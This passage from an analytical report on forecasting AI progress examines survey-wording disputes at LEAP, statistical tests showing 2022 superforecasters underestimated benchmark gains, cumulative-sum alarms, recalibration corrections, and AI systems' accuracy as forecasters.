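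Missing data also limit the choice of trend baseline. Only seven of the 62 systems have both a published estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon, which is too few for a baseline that predicts abilities from computing power. METR also produced 52 of the 71 measurements in the audit, so if its tasks favor AI, all 52 will be too high. Costa picked the systems by hand, so these proportions may not hold for AI systems in general. A forecaster who relies on METR's figures would still face the same problem.

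### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

Even when a question stays fixed, someone summarizing the answers can misstate them. In 2025 LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and asked its panelists what percentage of the panel would choose each description as the best match at the end of 2030. The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%, and the Forecasting Research Institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

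Critics pointed out that the question asked what share of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, not for a probability. A panelist who thinks 30% of the panel will choose it should answer 30%, whether they are 51% or 99% sure of that share. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute changed its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

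The expected share of the panel that chooses "rapid" can differ from the probability of rapid progress. Suppose 80% of the panel would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid, and 10% would if it were not. If p is the probability of rapid progress, the expected share is 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p). Setting this equal to 23% gives p = 19%. The gap is small here, but its size depends on guesses about how people will judge in 2030. The usual calibration check also doesn't work for the 23%, because the outcome will be a share of the panel rather than a yes or no.

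The scenarios also drew criticism. Even the slow one had AI handling roughly half of the freelance software jobs that take an expert eight hours, and panelists could not choose anything slower. One of the report's authors replied that the question asked for the "best matching" scenario, so the slow one also covers slower outcomes. That reading is fair, but a panelist who sees this much progress labeled "slow" may still raise her other forecasts.

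A similar argument followed in February 2026, when LEAP asked superforecasters when AI would beat them on a forecasting benchmark. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that "bullish" was the wrong word for the forecasters' answers and that the full report was more nuanced than the institute's summary. Good Judgment has a commercial interest, but readers could check its complaint against the full report, which was public.

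An institution should keep the exact question and every raw answer, and start a new series whenever the wording changes. For one round, it can give the old wording to a random half of the panel and the new wording to the rest. The difference between the halves measures the effect of the wording, which would otherwise look like a revision.

Some faults in wording show up before any outcome is known. After the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2070, which the survey defined as world output growing by more than 15% in a single year. According to Hadshar, they gave only a 3% chance to growth that fast by 2100. Growth by 2070 would also count as growth by 2100, so the second figure should be at least as high as the first. Experts made the same error by a wider margin, giving 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100. Anyone who tracked just one of these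 questions would not have seen that the answers depended on the label "transformative AI".

### The panel and the baseline

Comparing only the answers of people who responded to both surveys, as LEAP did, prevents the average from changing just because some people dropped out. An institution should also compare the first answers of people who left with those of people who stayed, in case skeptics are more likely to lose interest and leave.

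A forecasting institution should collect forecasts both before and after panelists discuss them. During the 2022 tournament, the spread of dates for advanced AI shrank by 38% among superforecasters and grew by 35% among AI specialists, though there were only nine specialists. Agreement reached through discussion may reflect better arguments, but it may also make everyone's errors more alike, in which case averaging the forecasts removes less of the error.

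Panelists who see their previous answers will make fewer careless changes, but they may also stay too close to those answers, which is the habit the institution is trying to measure. Showing previous answers to a random half of the panelists would show how much seeing them affects revisions.

The baseline needs a fixed formula, and for percentage scores a straight line in log-odds is a reasonable choice. Recording the baseline alongside the forecasts helps explain misses. If the panel misses and the baseline doesn't, as may have happened with Cybench, the panelists probably gave the trend too little weight. If both miss by about the same amount, as they would have on MATH in 2022, progress departed from the trend, and telling panelists to follow trends more closely would not have helped.

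### Where each outcome falls

For each resolved question, the institution records u, the share of the forecast's probability that lay below the actual score, as Prieto did for the Metaculus tournament. For questions about dates, u is the share that lay on dates later than the actual one, so a high u always means that AI advanced faster than expected. An unbiased panel's u values average 0.5.

The forecasts have to come from a fixed time before the outcome. The Metaculus crowd's last forecast on Barnett's question about MATH was 95%, and the result was 94.8%, but the answer was nearly public by then. Metaculus also set a scoring time of 15 December 2021 for the question, two days after it opened, and a forecast from that day is a much better measure of foresight.

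The institution must keep milestones that AI hasn't reached in its record. The simplest way is to turn every date forecast into yes-or-no forecasts of whether AI will reach the milestone by fixed days. Each 31 December, the institution looks up the probability the panel gave for that day and records whether AI had reached the milestone. An unreached milestone, such as a robot folding clothes, then counts as much as a reached one, such as an AI winning a mathematics contest.

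A forecasting institution should also record the reasons for its forecasts. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt scored his full probability distributions and assessed the reasoning he had published for them in advance. He became somewhat more hopeful that experts can forecast accurately with a little training and the right incentives.

### Testing the 2022 forecasts

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3% to the results AI later achieved on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the Mathematical Olympiad. Fisher's method combines such figures into a single test, but only if each is a tail probability, meaning the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one that occurred.

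The Forecasting Research Institute describes the three benchmark figures as probabilities of the "achieved outcomes". They are very likely tail probabilities. The chance of any exact score is close to zero, so 9.3% must cover a range of scores, most naturally "this score or higher". The Olympiad figure is the chance of gold by 2025, which is the early tail of a distribution of dates.

The exact value of that last figure, 2.3%, is less certain. For the date of advanced AI, participants gave the years by which they thought it had a 5%, a 50% and a 95% chance of arriving. If they answered the Olympiad question the same way, 2.3% is outside the range most of them gave, and it depends on how the analysts extended the curve.

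Fisher's statistic for n tail probabilities is

X = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ).

Small probabilities have large negative logarithms, so surprising outcomes make X large. If the forecasts are unbiased and the questions independent, X follows a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom, whose average is 2n. For the superforecasters,

X = −2 × (−2.38 − 2.63 − 1.60 − 3.77) = 20.8,

where an unbiased group would average 8. The chance of a value this high is about 0.008. If the Olympiad figure were really 5%, it would be 0.014. The domain experts' probabilities of 21.4%, 25.0%, 43.5% and 8.6% give X = 12.4, which an unbiased group would reach or exceed 13% of the time.

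The chance that all four outcomes would land in the top fifth of the superforecasters' expectations was about one in 600. That figure overstates the evidence because the top-fifth threshold was chosen from the results. Fisher's method avoids this problem and gives a p-value of 0.008. That value is one-sided, so an institution that would have been equally interested in forecasts of overly fast progress should double it.

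Correlation weakens the result much more. If each pair of questions has a correlation of r, then n questions carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With r = 0.5, four questions count as 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 1.6. A standard approximation divides both X and its degrees of freedom by the same 2.5. The superforecasters' result becomes 8.3 on 3.2 degrees of freedom, with a probability of about 0.05, and the experts' probability rises to about 0.2. At r = 0.8 the superforecasters' figure is 0.06.

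Nobody knows the true correlation, so an institution should publish the result for several values. It should also list the questions before they resolve. The tournament's 38 resolved questions included other indicators of AI progress, and the four that the institute highlighted may be the most striking. On this evidence, the superforecasters were probably too slow about AI. The experts may have been too, but four related questions are too few to tell.

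*Metaculus Q4 AI Benchmarking Bots Are Closing the Gap*, which compares AI forecasting programs with people, gives less weight to questions in correlated groups. An institution could likewise group the questions that a single advance in training might affect, and count each group as one or two questions.

### An alarm that runs all year

A yearly test can leave a bias unnoticed for months, but testing more often produces more false alarms. An institution that tests each quarter's new questions at the 5% level has a 19% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Factories face the same problem when they check whether a machine is drifting out of adjustment, and many use a running total called a cumulative sum.

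In its simplest form, the institution adds 1 whenever AI does better than the panel's median and subtracts 1 whenever it does worse, but never lets the total fall below zero:

S(new) = max(0, S(old) + e), where e is +1 or −1.

It raises an alarm when S reaches a chosen level. The table shows how many independent outcomes that takes on average.

| Alarm level | No bias (false alarm) | AI beats the median 65% of the time | AI beats the median 80% of the time |
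|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| 6 | 42 | 16 | 9 |
| 8 | 72 | 23 | 13 |

Raising the alarm level from 4 to 8 makes false alarms less than a third as frequent, but it doubles the time needed to detect a large bias. A second total with the signs reversed can detect forecasts that are too fast. Running both totals halves the average time before a false alarm.

The plus and minus signs ignore the size of an error. In AI Digest's survey for 2025, AI beat the median forecast on four of five benchmarks, but it beat the FrontierMath forecast by only 0.7 points. If SWE-bench Verified, the one overestimate, had been first in the list, the total would have reached 4 and set off the lowest alarm. Using e = 2u − 1 instead takes size into account, because an outcome close to the median then adds almost nothing to the total, though the alarm levels need recalculating. Outcomes that arrive on the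 same day should be averaged into a single entry so that their order can't affect the total.

AI may produce only a handful of independent surprises a year. At that rate, an alarm with a threshold of 8 could take three years to detect even a large bias, and by then the panel and the technology would have changed. A low threshold seems better, provided that an alarm leads only to a review, not an automatic correction.

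Sarma and colleagues suggest a different kind of trigger, which needs no record of errors and so works even when too few forecasts have resolved for statistics. Planners would reconsider their assumptions when AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or when AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. But somebody has to choose these triggers in advance, and a person who underestimates AI may choose ones that come too late.

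### Choosing a correction

Taking the median of a group's forecasts is the safest improvement, and it clearly helped in the 2022 tournament. But it removes only the errors that differ from person to person, so if everyone expects too little, the median forecast will also be too low.

A trend baseline can correct a shared error when panelists have ignored the trend. The tournament's medians did not beat trend extrapolation, which is a good reason to publish both. But baselines fail when the trend breaks, as it did for Go and MATH.

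Wider intervals help when forecasters are too sure of themselves. A commenter on *AI forecasting one year in* argued that the 2021 forecasts for MATH should have been much wider, because researchers had tried so few models and methods on the benchmark. Even a score of 80% within a year should have had more than a 5% chance. The commenter admitted this was hindsight, but the reasoning could serve as a rule for any new benchmark. Because widening favors neither direction, it does the least harm of all these corrections if it turns out to be unnecessary, but it also can't remove a one-sided error.

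*Statistical recalibration* adjusts probabilities by a formula fitted to past results. A common version works on the log-odds L:

L(corrected) = a + b × L.

A positive value of a raises every probability, and a value of b above 1 pushes probabilities away from 50%. Metaculus's adjusted forecast is more extreme than its ordinary crowd forecast and gives more weight to people with good records. It scored better than the ordinary forecast on AI questions. This is encouraging, but the score doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the more extreme probabilities and how much from the weighting.

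The formula is risky to use with few outcomes. For a calibrated group, the four probabilities in the Fisher test would average about 50%. To raise the superforecasters' four to that average while keeping b at 1, an analyst has to multiply all their odds by about 12. This turns an even chance into 92%, so the corrected forecasts would be accurate only if almost every later score beat the panel's median. Superforecasters also gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The same correction raises this to 11%, close to the domain experts' 9%. The higher figure may prove more accurate, but four related outcomes are too few to justify it.

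*Moving dates earlier* has the weakest support. It would have made the 2016 survey of AI researchers less accurate by Levermore's scoring, and the forecasts for 2025 in *AI 2027* needed to move later. Forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) can't yet be scored against outcomes, so any shift has to be estimated from forecasts of easier milestones, whose bias may not apply to HLMI.

Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, surveys experts about the chances of political events. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows the experts' median forecasts for six events, the same forecasts corrected for the experts' measured pessimism, and forecasts from Metaculus and three AI systems for comparison. Questions that have resolved, or that Metaculus has annulled, stay in the list to keep the record complete.

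AI forecasters could copy most of this. Keeping the raw forecast visible lets anyone see what the adjustment does and helps later researchers fit a better one. The dates need more care, because one AI system made its forecasts on 16 June, the experts finished on 27 July, and the Metaculus figures come from 11 August. The last forecaster could look like the best because it had eight more weeks of news than the first. An institution that publishes such a correction for AI should also publish the formula and the questions used to derive it, since a pessimistic bias measured on political questions may last longer than a bias about AI, which changes every few months.

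### What a correction from 2022 would have done in 2025

In the first round of Steinhardt's contest, which resolved in June 2022, forecasters underestimated the MMLU record by about 10 points. Suppose an institution had concluded that AI forecasts should be raised by 10 points, and had adjusted the forecasts in the AI Digest survey for 2025 accordingly. Epoch AI's figures show how the adjusted forecasts would have performed on the four benchmarks with percentage scores.

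| Benchmark | Median forecast | Outcome | Original miss | Raised forecast | New miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 too high | 98% | 17.1 too high |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% | 20.0 too low | 72% | 10.0 too low |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 too low | 70% | 2.6 too low |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 too low | 50% | 9.3 too high |

The correction would have halved the error on Cybench, but it would have more than doubled the error on SWE-bench Verified and ruined an almost perfect forecast for FrontierMath. The average miss would have fallen only from 10.1 points to 9.8. An institution that had based its correction on MATH, where the 2022 forecast was 38 points too low, would have predicted a score of 126% on SWE-bench Verified.

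Working in log-odds prevents impossible scores and does a little better here. Correcting for the same MMLU error in log-odds raises the SWE-bench forecast only to 92% and reduces the average miss to 8.5 points. But it still worsens the two forecasts that were too high or nearly right.

The more serious problem is that the correction was based on a different group of people. The 2025 respondents followed AI closely and expected rapid progress, so most of them may not have shared the earlier crowd's bias. Forecasters also learn from their mistakes. Todd corrected two of his own at the end of 2025, and an institution that then raised his forecasts because of his earlier record would have corrected for the same mistakes twice. Panelists who know that the institution will raise their answers may lower them in advance. An institution should therefore apply a correction only to the kind of question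 and the group of people it was based on, and let it expire unless new outcomes support it.

As a safeguard, the institution can apply only part of the measured shift, such as the fraction n / (n + m), where n is the number of independent outcomes behind the shift and m is the number at which the institution would trust the record as much as its starting assumption of no bias. With n = 1.6 and m = 5, the fraction is 24%, so a 10-point shift shrinks to 2.4 points. This would have made the SWE-bench forecast only slightly worse, but the Cybench forecast only slightly better, because a correction that is safe with so few outcomes is too small to help much.

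An institution should fit a correction on one year's outcomes and test it on unused questions from the next year. If it fits the correction to MATH outcomes and tests it on MMLU outcomes from the same year, one improvement in language models will drive both, and the correction will seem to work. The institution should keep the correction only if it beats both the uncorrected median and the trend baseline on the next year's questions.

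Some questions need the opposite correction. The dates researchers predicted for AI to fold clothes were too early, as were most of the dates company leaders promised, and the superforecasters of 2022 expected far too much carbon capture. Making all technology forecasts more optimistic because AI benchmark results exceeded expectations would have made each of these errors worse.

### AI forecasters as monitors

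An AI system can cheaply answer the same question every day in ten different wordings. It would be a useful monitor if its forecasts were good enough and it didn't share the panel's errors.

On general questions, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best people. In July 2026, several were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The benchmark includes questions about economic and other data series, and questions about events from prediction platforms. One system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on the platform questions, which more often require judgment about unusual events. The comparison is imperfect because the superforecasters last answered in 2024, and the institute has to estimate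 how they would do now.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* pointed out that Metaculus's professional forecasters had led AI by a large margin in the quarterly contests Metaculus had run since mid-2024. Those contests used only short-term questions, so they provide little evidence about how well either side forecasts events years away.

Forecasting scientific progress seems to be harder for AI. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models on advances in eight sciences between January 2024 and March 2026, using advances that came after the models' training data ended. GPT-5.4 picked the right technical approach from four options 79% of the time. But when asked whether an advance would happen by a given date, it was right only 49% of the time, less than the 57% it would have scored by always answering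 "no".

All six models predicted the advances too late on average. GPT-5.4's predictions were 9.5 months late and Claude Sonnet 4.5's were 12.6 months late. Giving models access to more of the earlier research generally improved their forecasts, but they still predicted the advances too late.

Part of this lateness comes from the choice of events. Every dated advance in the collection had happened by March 2026. GPT-5.4's training data end in August 2025, so its test covered only about seven months, and any forecast of 2027 counted as too late. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have looked late, just as skeptics look slow when they are judged only on limits AI has passed.

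Selection doesn't explain everything. GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 both have training data that end before 2024, so they were tested on the same full range of dates. GPT-4o's predictions were 36 months late on average and LLaMA 3.3's only five, so GPT-4o must have a large error of its own. LLaMA 3.3 was also the worst of the six at picking the right technical approach, so a model's knowledge of a field is a poor guide to how well it predicts timing.

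Agreement between AI forecasters and human panelists doesn't show that their forecasts are accurate, because both may expect progress too late. An institution should treat an AI system as one more panelist, with its own record of u values, and shouldn't use it to set corrections until that record shows how biased the system is on AI questions. Replacing a model with a newer one amounts to replacing a panelist, so the institution should keep collecting forecasts from the old version alongside the new one for a while.

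Good Judgment doubts that the top AI forecasters are independent of market prices. A system that copies the crowd can score well, but it will repeat the crowd's bias. Google DeepMind and xAI, which built two of the leading systems on ForecastBench, also develop the models whose progress an AI monitor would have to forecast. An institution can at least hide market prices and the panel's answers from its monitor and measure how much accuracy the monitor loses.
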